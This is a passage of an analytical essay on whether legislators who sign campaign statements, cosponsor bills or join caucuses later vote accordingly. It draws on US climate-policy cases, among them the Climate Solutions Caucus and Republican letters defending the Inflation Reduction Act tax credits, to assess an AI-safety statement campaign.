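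The order of events doesn't prove that the messages caused the scepticism. A climate bill, for example, could lead Democrats to speak up and Republicans to worry about energy prices shortly afterwards. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment in which 3,000 Americans read about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. This also made some of them more sceptical.

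An endorsement can backfire because it shows people which side supports a policy. Voters who know little about the policy may reasonably infer from their opponents' support that they would dislike its results. People also want to resemble their own group and differ from the other one. For *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) interviewed four former members of Congress, including Bob Inglis, a Republican who lost his seat after proposing a carbon tax. Inglis had spent his first six years in Congress dismissing climate change without looking into the science. "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it," he recalled. His family changed his mind, including a son who promised to vote for him but told him to clean up his act on the environment.

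Van Boven and his co-authors argue that Republicans oppose climate policy more because Democrats propose it than because they reject the science. In their surveys, 70% of Republicans believed in climate change in 2014 and 63% in 2016. They cite a 2003 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, in which students read about a generous or a strict welfare policy that 95% of one party in the House supposedly supported. Liberal students favoured whichever version Democrats supported, and conservative students favoured whichever version Republicans supported.

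In *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, the same three researchers (Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman, 2018) found a similar pattern for a climate policy. Democrats supported it more than Republicans whoever endorsed it, but the gap was wider when Democrats endorsed it and Republicans opposed it than the other way round. People who knew more about the policy were more divided. A campaign therefore can't count on public education to narrow the gap once one party has adopted its cause.

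The damage may not show up in national polls. Suppose a Democratic leader's endorsement raises support for an AI bill by ten points among Democratic voters and lowers it by ten among Republicans. Overall support hardly changes, but a Republican legislator who signed a statement last year now has to defend it to more hostile primary voters.

This seems to conflict with Fong's finding that members of Congress follow colleagues from the other party. But those followers had cosponsored at least five of the colleague's bills, and most of the votes were on technical subjects that few voters noticed. Voters mostly hear from the other party's most famous politicians, on the most divisive subjects. Whether people follow a cue from the other party or move away from it probably depends on whether they trust the person giving it and how much attention the subject has already had.

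### Specialists or a longer list

If legislators follow trusted specialists, a campaign should gain more from a few well-chosen signatories than from a long list of little-known ones. In Fong's data, the most-followed 20% of members account for 67% of all connections, while 35% of members have no regular followers. Members in the top fifth therefore have, on average, about eight times as many followers as the rest ((67 ÷ 20) ÷ (33 ÷ 80) ≈ 8).

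Expertise, like popularity, helps legislators influence their colleagues. In *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress*, Curry interviewed congressional staff and studied every amendment offered on the House floor from 2005 to 2008. He found that committees could still influence colleagues through their expertise, even where party leaders had bypassed the usual committee process. This suggests that the Commons committee that recommended an AI safety bill in November 2026 could sway more MPs than another fifty names on ControlAI's list, although ten of the committee's eleven members had never signed.

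A single specialist usually has a small effect. On an average bill, a new committee member with 40 regular allies would change about one vote (40 × 0.029 ≈ 1.2). The effect might be larger on a new subject, where members have less other information to rely on, or when a prominent member of a party switches sides in public, as Senator Marsha Blackburn did in 2025 before the Senate voted on blocking state AI laws. Leaders can bring far more of their own party with them, but they risk putting off the other party's voters. Recruiting a respected figure from each party at about the same time would reduce that risk.

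ControlAI's list is only weak evidence on whether legislators follow their colleagues. Recruitment slowed after the hundredth name, perhaps because the most willing legislators had already signed. If a growing total attracted new signatories by itself, recruitment should have sped up.

The dates of the signatures would be more informative, especially if the campaign planned the comparison in advance. It could pair specialists who have similar numbers of regular allies, using early day motions to see which MPs usually sign together. It could then toss a coin to decide which specialist in each pair to brief first, and count how many of each one's allies signed over the next three months. The campaign would have to avoid contacting those allies during that time, and it would need many pairs to detect an effect as small as the ones Zelizer and Fong found.

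## Cosponsors who vote against their own bills

When a legislator follows a colleague in signing a campaign's list, the campaign gains little unless that legislator later votes in line with the signature. The best records for checking this come from the US Congress, where some cosponsored bills reach a roll call and researchers can compare each cosponsor's signature with their vote. ControlAI's statement has no bill attached, so researchers can't make this comparison for its signatories.

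Cosponsoring a bill is almost as easy as signing a statement. The House has allowed it since 1967 and dropped its limit of 25 names per bill at the end of the 1970s. Harbridge (2010), in *Congressional Agenda Control and the Decline of Bipartisan Cooperation*, shows that the share of House bills with at least one cosponsor rose from 28% in 1973 and 1974 to 72% thirty years later, when the median cosponsored bill had eleven cosponsors. No more than 6% of cosponsored bills had over a hundred names, so lists as long as ControlAI's stayed unusual.

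Most bills fail, and according to *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024), members face "no real consequences" when a bill they cosponsored doesn't pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* (2023) states that members may sign on to a bill for reasons unrelated to its text, so cosponsorship "should not be equated with a vote for final passage".

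One such reason is who else has signed. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Pereira, Preti and colleagues, 2026) studied bills from 1973 to 2025 and found that members' decisions to join a bill depended more on past ties to the people already on it than on ties to its sponsor. Whole groups also signed together. Among House bills with 51 names, one in ten had exactly the same 51 as another bill. A member who signs as part of a standing group may know very little about the bill's contents.

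### Why reneging is rare

House members seldom vote against bills they have cosponsored. Bernhard and Sulkin (2013), in *Commitment and Consequences*, examined every House cosponsorship decision from 1989 to 2004. They argue that cosponsorship works as a commitment between colleagues, which makes legislative deals possible because sponsors can rely on their cosponsors' support. The voting records fit this argument. Members rarely backed out, and those who did had more trouble winning support for their own bills afterwards.

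Reneging was more common among senior members, members with safe seats and those with extreme views. Bernhard and Sulkin argue that secure members have less to lose by annoying colleagues and voters. Reneging was also more common on bills whose content had changed since the member signed.

The rarity of votes against cosponsored bills doesn't by itself show that members feel bound by a signature. Harbridge assumes that members cosponsor bills they favour, and such members would vote yes without any sense of obligation. The later loss of support is better evidence of a commitment, because agreement with the bill alone wouldn't produce it. But it could also happen because a member is drifting away from former allies, and so votes against some old commitments and attracts fewer cosponsors, even if nobody means to punish anyone.

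If colleagues do enforce these commitments, a statement campaign is at a disadvantage. A bill's sponsor can refuse to help with a cosponsor's next bill. ControlAI can publicise the name of an MP who signs its statement and then votes the other way, but it has no vote or signature to withhold. In this respect a statement is more like an election promise, which legislators keep much less reliably than cosponsorship commitments. *Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress* reports that members routinely broke their promises on environmental protection, and were much more likely to break pro-environment promises than anti-environment ones. Whether they broke a promise depended partly on the likely consequences for policy.

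### Pressure from voters and leaders

Kirkland and Harden (2016), in *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures*, compared cosponsorship with final votes in the lower chambers of 46 state legislatures to find which members were most likely to waffle, meaning cosponsor a bill and then vote against it. Waffling was most likely among legislators whose districts and party leaders wanted different things, either because the district was moderate and the leaders extreme or the reverse. A legislator in this position can please the district by cosponsoring a bill and the leaders by voting against it.

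The pattern was stronger in majority parties, especially where the majority had considerable control over the agenda. Majority leaders can rewrite a bill before the vote, so their members may have to choose between the leaders' version and the one they cosponsored.

Kirkland and Harden then used the state results to predict behaviour in the US House of 2011 and 2012, when Republicans had the majority. Democrats reneged more often the more ideologically extreme their districts were, but among Republicans the district made no difference. Kirkland and Harden say this matches their predictions, but it is only one Congress, and the effect appeared in the minority party, whereas in the states it was stronger in the majority. The Democrats could also have reneged for a simpler reason. Bills had to get past the Republican majority to reach the floor, and members from very liberal districts were probably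 the quickest to dislike the result.

*When Legislators Change Their Minds* (Kang et al., 2026) finds a similar split between the parties on foreign policy. From 1990 to 2024, House members in the minority were generally more likely than those in the majority to vote against foreign policy bills they had endorsed. On trade, majority members more often avoided the problem by missing the vote, and a count of "no" votes would not include those absences.

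### The USA Freedom Act

The most striking case of reneging was on 22 May 2014, when the House passed the USA Freedom Act by 303 votes to 121. According to Kirkland and Harden, 76 of the bill's 152 cosponsors voted no.

Legislators who hadn't cosponsored the bill were much more likely to vote for it than those who had. Only 45 of them voted no (121 − 76). Even if the other 76 cosponsors all voted yes, 227 of the yes votes came from non-cosponsors (303 − 76). So at most 17% of the non-cosponsors who voted were against the bill (45 ÷ 272), compared with half of the cosponsors.

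The cosponsors voted against the bill because its text had changed. The original was meant to end the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed the year before. Shortly before the vote, House leaders and the White House agreed on looser limits, and several civil liberties groups withdrew their support. The members who cared most about surveillance had been the most likely to cosponsor the bill, and many of them now thought it was too weak.

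All 76 reneged by the usual definition, but it seems wrong to say that most of them broke a commitment, because they had agreed to support a different bill. The 76 or so who voted yes could also say they had kept their word, since a weak limit on surveillance may be better than none. Harden and Kirkland argue more generally in *Indecision in American Legislatures* that a good legislator should sometimes change course in response to new information.

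Changes to a bill's text also give cosponsors a convenient excuse to vote no, as they could have for Senator John McCain when he turned against climate bills. Voting records don't show whether a cosponsor wanted a stronger bill, had lost interest or had given in to the party. The member's next actions are more informative. Someone who votes no and then sponsors a stronger version has clearly kept the original position.

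ControlAI's signatories could face the same choice. One might reasonably vote against a bill that only requires companies to publish safety plans, because it doesn't bind the companies enough. A campaign could make such votes easier to interpret by asking legislators early which provisions they would insist on, although some would then refuse to sign.

### Bills that never reach a vote

Cosponsors can vote against their own bill only if it reaches a vote, and most cosponsored bills don't. Harbridge calls a bill bipartisan if at least 20% of its cosponsors come from the party opposite the sponsor's. In each Congress between 1973 and 2004, only 3% to 8% of bipartisan bills reached a roll call, compared with 1% to 5% of other cosponsored bills.

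Suppose members cosponsor bills 1,000 times, and 50 of those cosponsorships are on bills that reach a roll call. If members vote no in 2 of those 50 cases, the recorded reneging rate is 4%. If they would also have voted no in 30% of the other 950 cases, or 285 times, the true rate would be (2 + 285) ÷ 1,000, or about 29%. These figures are invented, but voting records couldn't rule them out because they only cover bills that reach a roll call.

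Counting only bills that get a vote also biases the sample towards loyal cosponsors. Party leaders prefer bills that unite their own members, and a majority-party cosponsor of such a bill has little reason to switch. Bills that would have embarrassed their cosponsors are more likely to stay in committee, and a cosponsor can help keep a bill there by refusing to sign a discharge petition. Voice votes create some bias in the other direction, because the House passes many uncontroversial bills this way, without recording names, and presumably few cosponsors object to those.

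Harbridge shows how much the leaders' choices can skew votes as a measure of bipartisanship. The share of cosponsored bills that were bipartisan stayed between 47% and 61% throughout the period and fell only slightly. The share of final votes on House bills in which majorities of both parties were on the same side fell far more, from about 80% in 1973 to about 40% in 1994. She argues that members were still willing to work with the other party, but leaders brought fewer of the bills they agreed on to a vote.

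| Congress | Bipartisan bills reaching a roll call | Other cosponsored bills reaching a roll call |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 7% | 2% |
| 1983–84 | 6% | 5% |
| 1993–94 | 3% | 3% |
| 1999–2000 | 8% | 3% |
| 2003–04 | 7% | 3% |

The explanation works well up to the early 1990s but less well after that. Bipartisan bills soon had as good a chance of a vote as in the 1970s, yet agreement between the parties in roll calls declined again after 2001. In her later book, *Is Bipartisanship Dead?*, Harbridge still concludes that bipartisanship is "just hidden from view", since people judge Congress mainly by its recorded votes.

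The newer figures from Pereira and colleagues partly support her. As Congress polarised, bills with a few cosponsors kept their share of cross-party support, while bills with a few dozen became markedly more partisan. The largest groups of cosponsors are more mixed, partly because nobody can collect 300 names in the House without including both parties. A long multi-party list is therefore less impressive than it looks if the campaign had to approach everyone to get it.

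Bills with cosponsors from both parties are more likely to win bipartisan votes. From 1973 to 2000, majorities of both parties voted the same way on about a third of the bipartisan bills that reached a roll call, compared with about 15% of other bills. The remaining two thirds or so of the bipartisan bills failed to win a majority of one party or the other. Harbridge's measure counts a bill with eleven cosponsors as bipartisan if three are from the opposite party, and three members can rarely bring the rest of their party with them. AI bills in Congress will probably follow much the same pattern.

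### Supporting a bill that can't pass

Some legislators may cosponsor a bill because they expect it to fail. In 2010 the Senate voted on a bill to create a commission that would propose ways to reduce the federal deficit. President Obama supported the idea, and several Republicans had cosponsored the bill. After Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, came out against it, six of those Republicans voted no. The bill got 53 votes and needed 60, so their support would have brought it to 59.

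The bill was still recognisably the one the six had signed, but McConnell's position had changed and a yes vote could now help to create the commission. The six may have signed sincerely and then given in to pressure, or they may never have expected to have to vote. Either way, their signatures did not become votes when the sponsors needed them.

Kirkland and Harden also mention eight Democrats who cosponsored a 2012 bill on Federal Reserve transparency and then voted against it along with their leaders. The bill passed by such a wide margin that their votes couldn't change the result, so party loyalty seems a better explanation than fear of the policy.

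Dobson (2026), in *Selective Reciprocity in Bipartisan Collaboration*, looked for a broader pattern in 401,720 bills from 43 state legislatures. Where one party held at least two thirds of the seats, members of the minority continued to cosponsor the majority's bills but got little support in return. Cynthia Thielen, a Republican, served for 30 years in Hawaii's House, where her party never had more than eight of the 51 seats. She cosponsored majority bills nearly 80% of the time, and Democrats supported hers at about half that rate. Dobson concludes that secure majorities support the minority's bills mainly when those bills are unlikely to pass, which lets the majority look cooperative without giving up any control over policy.

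Dobson identifies bills as unlikely to pass if they stalled, especially in committee or before a floor vote. But two explanations would produce the same record of popular bills that stalled. Majority members may have signed a bill because they knew it was doomed, or they may have sincerely supported it, only for their leaders to block it. The second explanation is essentially Harbridge's account of Congress.

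Schilling, Matthews and Kreitzer studied more than 73,000 bills in Texas and argue that legislators cosponsor routine bills mainly to take positions that help with re-election, but treat key bills as questions of policy. If the same is true of AI, cosponsorships collected while the subject is obscure will be a poor guide to votes on a major bill.

### The electoral reward for signing

A legislator can benefit from cosponsoring a bill without having to act on it. Harbridge compared members' cosponsorships with how well their party's presidential candidates had done in their districts. The two had little relationship until the early 1990s. From 1993 onwards, members whose party was weaker in the district cosponsored more bipartisan bills, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.65. Members can list these bills on their websites and mention them to newspapers deciding whom to endorse.

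Carmack, Dolšak and Prakash (2022), in *For Democrats, trying to slow climate change is good politics*, tried to measure the electoral reward for cosponsoring the Green New Deal. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced the resolution in February 2019, calling for a shift to renewable energy and help for disadvantaged communities. Of the 232 Democrats in the House, 102 cosponsored it. Carmack and colleagues analysed the 386 seats where the incumbent stood again in 2020, adjusting for each candidate's 2018 vote share and for district characteristics such as income, occupation and race. Democrats who had cosponsored the resolution did 2.1 percentage points better than those who hadn't.

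The estimate is a correlation, and it may partly reflect other differences between the Democrats who signed and those who didn't. Many who didn't sign had won competitive districts in 2018, an unusually good year for their party, and were likely to lose vote share in 2020 whatever they did about climate. Adjusting for the 2018 result doesn't fully solve this, because the same vote share could reflect a reliably Democratic district or a temporary surge in a Republican one.

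Even if signing caused the whole 2.1-point difference, signing a little-known statement would probably help a legislator less. Endorsement by the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had no detectable relationship with vote share, and neither did high scores from the League of Conservation Voters. Carmack and colleagues suggest that Republican attacks made the Green New Deal famous, so voters were more likely to know who had signed it.

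The Green New Deal resolution would have had no legal force even if Congress had adopted it, which makes it unusually similar to a campaign statement. In March 2019 McConnell brought it to an early Senate vote, hoping to divide the Democrats. Nobody voted yes, and forty-three senators, including Markey, protested by voting "present", which formally takes no side.

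## House Republicans on climate: a caucus, a letter and the votes that followed

McConnell's early vote on the Green New Deal made Democrats take a public position on a text with no legal force. House Republican leaders had done much the same to some of their own members eight months earlier. In July 2018 Steve Scalise, the party's whip, brought up a non-binding resolution against carbon taxes. About twenty conservative groups had asked for the vote because, according to Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?*, they wanted members on the record before the November elections.

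Only four of the 43 Republicans in the Climate Solutions Caucus, a bipartisan group of House members, voted against the resolution. Joining the caucus was much like signing a statement, since it was public and easy and didn't commit members to any particular bill. The House kept voting on climate and energy afterwards, so the membership list can be compared with how those members voted.

### How the caucus grew

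The idea for the caucus came from Citizens' Climate Lobby, a volunteer group that wants to tax carbon and return the revenue to the public. Inside Climate News' *These Republicans Claim Climate Caucus Credentials, but Their Votes Tell Another Story* reports that Jay Butera, a retired businessman and volunteer for the group, spent nearly three years looking for a Republican willing to lead the caucus. He found Carlos Curbelo of Florida, who founded it in February 2016 with Ted Deutch, a Florida Democrat.

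Members joined the caucus in pairs, one from each party. It reached 20 members in 2016, and Axios' *House climate caucus adds six new members* (2018) counts 84 members by June 2018, 70 of whom had joined since Donald Trump's election. ThinkProgress reports that many Democrats were waiting for a place, so the caucus could grow only as fast as Republicans agreed to join. This gave it a reason to accept almost any Republican. One Republican member, Matt Gaetz, introduced a bill to abolish the Environmental Protection Agency in February 2017, nine months before he joined.

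The founders told the House that the caucus would educate members on "economically-viable options to reduce climate risk", according to *Climate Solutions Caucus*, an archived Citizens' Climate Lobby page from February 2018. That purpose did not require members to support a carbon tax. The lobby expected members to go further later. In its *Bipartisan Climate Solutions Caucus welcomes 6 new members, now at 84* (2018), the lobby's vice president, Danny Richter, calls joining the "first rung on the ladder" and sponsoring a bill the next one.

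The lobby recruited in much the same way as ControlAI. On 12 June 2018 nearly 1,200 of its volunteers attended more than 500 meetings in Congress. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said he had joined the caucus after meeting several constituents, some of them from the lobby.

### An easy vote and a hard one

The caucus did well in its first test, in July 2017, when Scott Perry, a Republican, tried to remove from a defence bill a requirement for the Pentagon to study the security risks of climate change. Forty-six Republicans joined every Democrat to defeat his amendment, including 22 of the 24 Republicans then in the caucus. Nawaguna (2017), in *On Climate Issues, House GOP Warms Gradually*, reports that only one caucus member voted for the amendment, so the remaining Republican member presumably missed the vote. Outside the caucus, about one Republican in nine opposed it.

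A year later the resolution against carbon taxes passed by 229 votes to 180, with six Republicans voting no. Roll Call's *Most GOP Climate Caucus Members Back Anti-Carbon Tax Measure* counts all six as caucus members, while Inside Climate News counts four.

The membership lists support the lower number. Of the six, Curbelo, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, Brian Fitzpatrick and Mia Love are on the lobby's list from February 2018, but Trey Hollingsworth and Francis Rooney aren't. Rooney joined in late September, two months after the vote, according to Sunshine State News' *Francis Rooney Joins Climate Solutions Caucus* (2018). Hollingsworth is also missing from the list in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Relaunch of the bipartisan Climate Solutions Caucus in the House* (2019), so he had probably never joined.

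The total of 43 also includes the delegates from American Samoa and Puerto Rico, who can't vote on the House floor. Of the 41 members who could have voted no, four did, or about 10%. Based on the party totals in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes for Scalise Resolution Opposing Carbon Taxes*, 2 of the 194 other Republicans voted no, or 1%. Caucus members were therefore about ten times as likely as other Republicans to vote no, though about 90% of them didn't.

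The caucus's Republicans could have defeated the resolution. Ryan Costello, another caucus member, voted "present", and only six House Republicans missed the vote, so at least 30 caucus Republicans must have voted yes (41 − 4 − 1 − 6). If 25 of them had voted no instead, the resolution would have failed by 204 to 205.

The two votes differed mainly in the political risk of voting no. A Republican could defend a Pentagon study as a matter of national security. In 2018, a no vote meant opposing the whip's own resolution and appearing to favour a new tax four months before an election.

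### How much of the difference was selection

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores every member of Congress each year on a set of votes. In 2017 caucus Republicans sided with the group on an average of 16% of 35 House votes, or between five and six votes each. House Republicans as a whole averaged 5%, or about two votes, and House Democrats averaged 94%.

Some of that gap must have existed before anyone joined the caucus. Inside Climate News found that nearly 70% of its 35 Republicans held competitive seats, when less than a sixth of all House seats were competitive. Years later, Curbelo himself described "a self-selection process" in *Vulnerable House Republicans flock to climate caucus* (Cama, 2024), arguing that anyone who can win a swing district probably already has a moderate voting record.

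Early in his first term, Rooney told the lobby's volunteers that he wasn't sure how much of climate change humans had caused. When they met him in person a year later, his answer was "just about all of it". Valk reports in *Republican Rooney emerges as a leader on climate change* that Rooney attributed the change to his own reading, including a report by the UN's climate panel. Rooney voted against Scalise's resolution and cosponsored a carbon tax bill before he joined the caucus, so anyone who looked only at the later membership list would wrongly credit the caucus with his vote.

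Researchers could use the League's scores to compare members' records before and after they joined with those of similar Republicans who stayed out, but nobody seems to have published this comparison. The few facts available suggest that members started close to the party line. Every caucus Republican who was in Congress in 2015 voted that year to block President Obama's plan to cut emissions from power stations.

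Norman Ornstein, a scholar of Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Inside Climate News that many caucuses exist so that members can identify with a cause. A member with worried constituents can join one without angering party leaders or attracting a primary challenger. He added that a caucus can still prepare a bill for a time when one might pass. The same caucus may serve both purposes, and neither would show up in its early voting record.

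### The case for the caucus

The members who voted for the 2018 resolution said they had been consistent. Fred Upton, who sponsored the 2011 bill against regulating greenhouse gases, joined the caucus in January 2018. He told Roll Call that he had never liked carbon taxes. Others pointed out that the resolution described a plain tax, while most advocates wanted one that returned the money to households. Bob Inglis, who by then ran a group campaigning for a carbon tax, wrote that he might have voted yes because the resolution was useless.

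These members broke no promise, since they had never said they would support a carbon tax. But the argument that they objected only to a badly designed tax is much less convincing, because they soon had an alternative to support. Within a week of the vote, Curbelo introduced a bill to charge $24 per ton of carbon, spend most of the money on infrastructure and pause some federal regulation. By late September it had two Republican cosponsors, Fitzpatrick and Rooney. The members had also had an earlier chance in January 2018, six months before the vote, when Don Beyer, a Democrat in the caucus, introduced a bill that returned the revenue to the public. He had spent weeks looking for a Republican cosponsor and found none.

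Flannery Winchester, writing for Citizens' Climate Lobby, emphasized that no Republican had opposed the same resolution in 2016, while six did in 2018. The number of cosponsors had also fallen, from 155 in 2013 to 82 and then 48. She partly credited the caucus with both changes. Her colleague Steve Valk told Inside Climate News that even a handful of no votes was a victory, because a no vote would count against a member when leaders made committee assignments.

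The rise from zero to six dissenters deserves some weight because half of it came from members who changed position. Curbelo, Ros-Lehtinen and Love were all in the House in 2016 and did not oppose the resolution then, although Curbelo had founded the caucus four months earlier. Two years later all three voted no. The other three dissenters had entered the House in 2017, and only one of them was in the caucus.

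The fall in cosponsors is weak evidence because most of it (73 of 107) happened between 2013 and 2016, before the caucus could have had much effect. The next vote on the resolution, in March 2024, weakens that evidence further.

| Vote on the resolution | Result | Republicans against | Cosponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 237–163 | 0 | 82 |
| July 2018 | 229–180 | 6 | 48 |
| March 2024 | 222–196 | 1 | 21 |

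Fitzpatrick was the only House Republican to vote against the 2024 resolution condemning a carbon tax, the Washington Examiner's *All but one House Republican votes to condemn carbon tax* reports. The resolution had only 21 cosponsors, according to Americans for Tax Reform, a group that urged members to vote for it. The vote suggests that the smaller number of cosponsors didn't mean Republicans were warming to a carbon tax.

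### Losses and a relaunch

None of the six dissenters had gone back on their vote by 2024, but five had left the House. Curbelo and Love lost their seats in November 2018, Ros-Lehtinen retired, and Rooney and Hollingsworth left over the next few years. Fitzpatrick, the only one left, voted no again. These few members held their position for as long as anyone could observe it, but Republican dissent nearly disappeared because similar Republicans didn't replace them.

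The caucus lost a third of its Republicans at the polls in 2018, according to *Solutions Caucus meets — but only 4 members show up* (Sobczyk, 2019), and others had retired. It had 45 Republicans at the end of 2018 and 22 at its relaunch in June 2019. Two of the 22 were new, so about 44% of the earlier Republican members (20 of 45) remained. Only four members attended the first meeting, according to the article's title.

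Membership probably didn't cause those defeats, since caucus Republicans disproportionately held the districts that Democrats were most likely to win that year. But a campaign loses those supporters whatever the reason. Legislators from marginal seats are often the easiest to recruit to a moderate-sounding cause outside their party's usual concerns, and they are also the most likely to be out of office after the next election.

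Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, revived the caucus in 2023. Daily Caller's *Dozens of House Republicans Team Up With Dems To Revive Group* (2023) reports that it had 29 members from each party. Eight months later, the House held the carbon tax vote in which one Republican dissented. ProPublica's *House Vote 97* lists only six Republicans as absent or voting "present", so most of the caucus's 29 Republicans must have voted for the resolution.

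By then Republicans also had their own climate caucus, the Conservative Climate Caucus, which John Curtis of Utah founded in 2021. Cama reports that it had 82 members in May 2024, including several committee chairs who strongly supported fossil fuels. Its members averaged 5% on the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard for 2023, against 4% for all House Republicans. With a third or more of the party in the caucus, membership predicted almost nothing about how someone voted overall. Cama does credit the group with some success on a narrower issue, helping to defeat amendments that would have cut energy efficiency programmes.

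### Two letters about tax credits

Garbarino also organised a more specific statement, about the Inflation Reduction Act. President Biden's 2022 climate law gave tax credits to companies that built wind farms, solar plants, battery factories and other clean energy projects. No Republican had voted for it. Much of the investment went to Republican districts, but Republicans still planned to repeal the law if they won the 2024 elections.

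In August 2024, 18 House Republicans wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson about the Inflation Reduction Act (Garbarino, Valadao and Chavez-DeRemer, 2024). They called the law deeply flawed but warned against ending its energy tax credits too early, especially where companies had already started building. They argued that a full repeal would mean the government had spent billions of dollars and got almost nothing for it.

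Trump, who wanted the credits gone, won in November, and Republicans won control of both chambers. This was a good test of whether the 18 had meant it. Three of them lost their seats and Curtis moved to the Senate. The other 14 all signed a second letter, dated 9 March 2025, along with seven House Republicans who had not signed the first. The signatories asked Jason Smith, chairman of the committee that writes tax law, to make any changes "in a targeted and pragmatic fashion" (House Republicans, 2025). They objected to early phase-outs and to limits on transferability, the rule that lets a company sell its tax credits to another firm.

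The letter contains no threat to vote against anything, but Garbarino made one when he told Politico that more than 20 members were saying, "Don't just think you can repeal these things and have our support" (Siegel and Bikales (2025), in *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits*).

Other signatories soon sounded less firm. Buddy Carter of Georgia had a $7.6 billion Hyundai plant in his district and talked about it constantly, but when asked how far he would go to defend the credits, he said, "For me, it's not a red line." Erin Houchin of Indiana said she wanted a thoughtful approach to which credits to keep, "if any". Dan Newhouse of Washington saw the letter as a way to keep the subject under discussion. *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans* (Brugger, 2025) reported all of this three days after the date on the letter, where Smith could read it. Smith said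 he had now received that letter twice.

### How the 21 voted

Republicans put the changes to the credits into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which also extended the tax cuts of Trump's first term and paid for border security and defence. The table tracks the 21 signatories of the March letter across two further texts and the two House votes.

| Signatory | August 2024 letter | Statement of 14 May | Vote of 22 May | Letter of 6 June | Vote of 3 July |
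|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Amodei | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Don Bacon | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Rob Bresnahan | Not in House | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Buddy Carter | Signed | No | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Juan Ciscomani | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Gabe Evans | Not in House | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Vince Fong | No | No | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
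| Andrew Garbarino | Signed | Signed | Missed it | Signed | Yes |
| Erin Houchin | Signed | No | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Jeff Hurd | Not in House | Signed | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| John James | No | No | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| David Joyce | Signed | Signed | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Thomas Kean | Signed | No | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Jen Kiggans | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
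| Young Kim | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Nick LaLota | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Michael Lawler | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Ryan Mackenzie | Not in House | No | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Mariannette Miller-Meeks | Signed | No | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Dan Newhouse | No | Signed | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| David Valadao | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | Yes |

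The lists of Republicans who didn't vote yes show how the signatories of the March letter voted. In May there were five, and the only signatory among them was Garbarino, who according to the Speaker had fallen asleep at the back (Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025)). In July there were two, Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick, and neither had signed the letter. The Clerk of the House records nobody as absent that day.

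So all 21 voted for the final bill. Their support for the credits shrank in stages before that. Fourteen of them signed the statement of 14 May and at least 11 signed the letter of 6 June. (Brugger (2025), in *13 House Republicans urge Senate to save green credits*, counts one more name than the 12 on the copy that Fitzpatrick's office published, so one "not listed" in the table may be wrong.)

The signatories also asked for less. In March they had opposed early phase-outs. In May, when Smith's committee published its text, the 14 praised what they called "reasonable phase-out schedules" and asked for three changes to them (Office of Congresswoman Jen Kiggans, *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform*, 2025). By then Kiggans and Garbarino had introduced their own bill to phase out the credits more gently, cosponsored by six other signatories.

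By the vote eight days later, the House text had become worse from their point of view. It now ended several credits for any project that didn't begin construction within 60 days of the bill becoming law. Twenty of the 21 still voted for it. Two weeks later, House Republicans (2025) led by Kiggans wrote to Senate leaders that the 60-day limit threatened projects across the country, and asked the Senate to fix the bill, which nearly all of them had just supported. They also said they were proud to have prevented a full repeal.

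### What they got

The final law, which Trump signed on 4 July, went some way towards the three changes.

| Request | House bill, May | Final law, July |
|---|---|---|
| Let projects qualify by starting construction, not by finishing | 60 days to start, plus a deadline for finishing | Wind and solar projects got a year to start; later ones must be running by the end of 2027 |
| More workable limits on suppliers linked to China and other rivals | Very strict limits | A capped share of costs may come from such suppliers |
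| Keep credits transferable | New restrictions | Still transferable, except to certain foreign-linked buyers |

These changes improved on the House bill but fell far short of the ten-year timetable that the signatories had defended in March. The law also ended the tax credit for electric car buyers that September. Three days after signing it, Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten the definition of starting construction, which made the most valuable concession harder to use.

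It's difficult to say how much of this the signatories achieved. Scalise, by then the majority leader, had told reporters in March that he would like all the credits repealed. Congress didn't go that far, and a public list of 21 objectors in a party with a majority of a few seats must have made leaders more cautious. But the concessions to the three requests came from the Senate, where a group of Senate Republicans (2025) had warned against full repeal in April. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, according to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Any Republican senator who voted yes could have stopped it by voting no. Energy companies also lobbied both chambers throughout.

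In the House, the signatories had the same power and didn't use it. The bill passed in May by 215 to 214, so any one of them could have defeated it by voting no. Johnson joked that the real margin was 217 to 214, counting two Republicans who had missed the vote by accident. Even with that margin, two signatories could have defeated it. Two would also have been enough in July, when the vote was 218 to 214, because they would have made it a 216 to 216 tie, and a tied vote fails in the House.

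Twenty-one signers were therefore far more than needed. Leaders had to know whether any two of them would really vote no, and Carter had more or less said how he would vote. The narrow majority gave the same leverage to conservatives who wanted the opposite. Brecheen and Roy led a letter urging colleagues to "reject half-measures" and repeal the credits completely, and the last changes before the May vote moved the bill closer to their position.

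### Why nobody voted no

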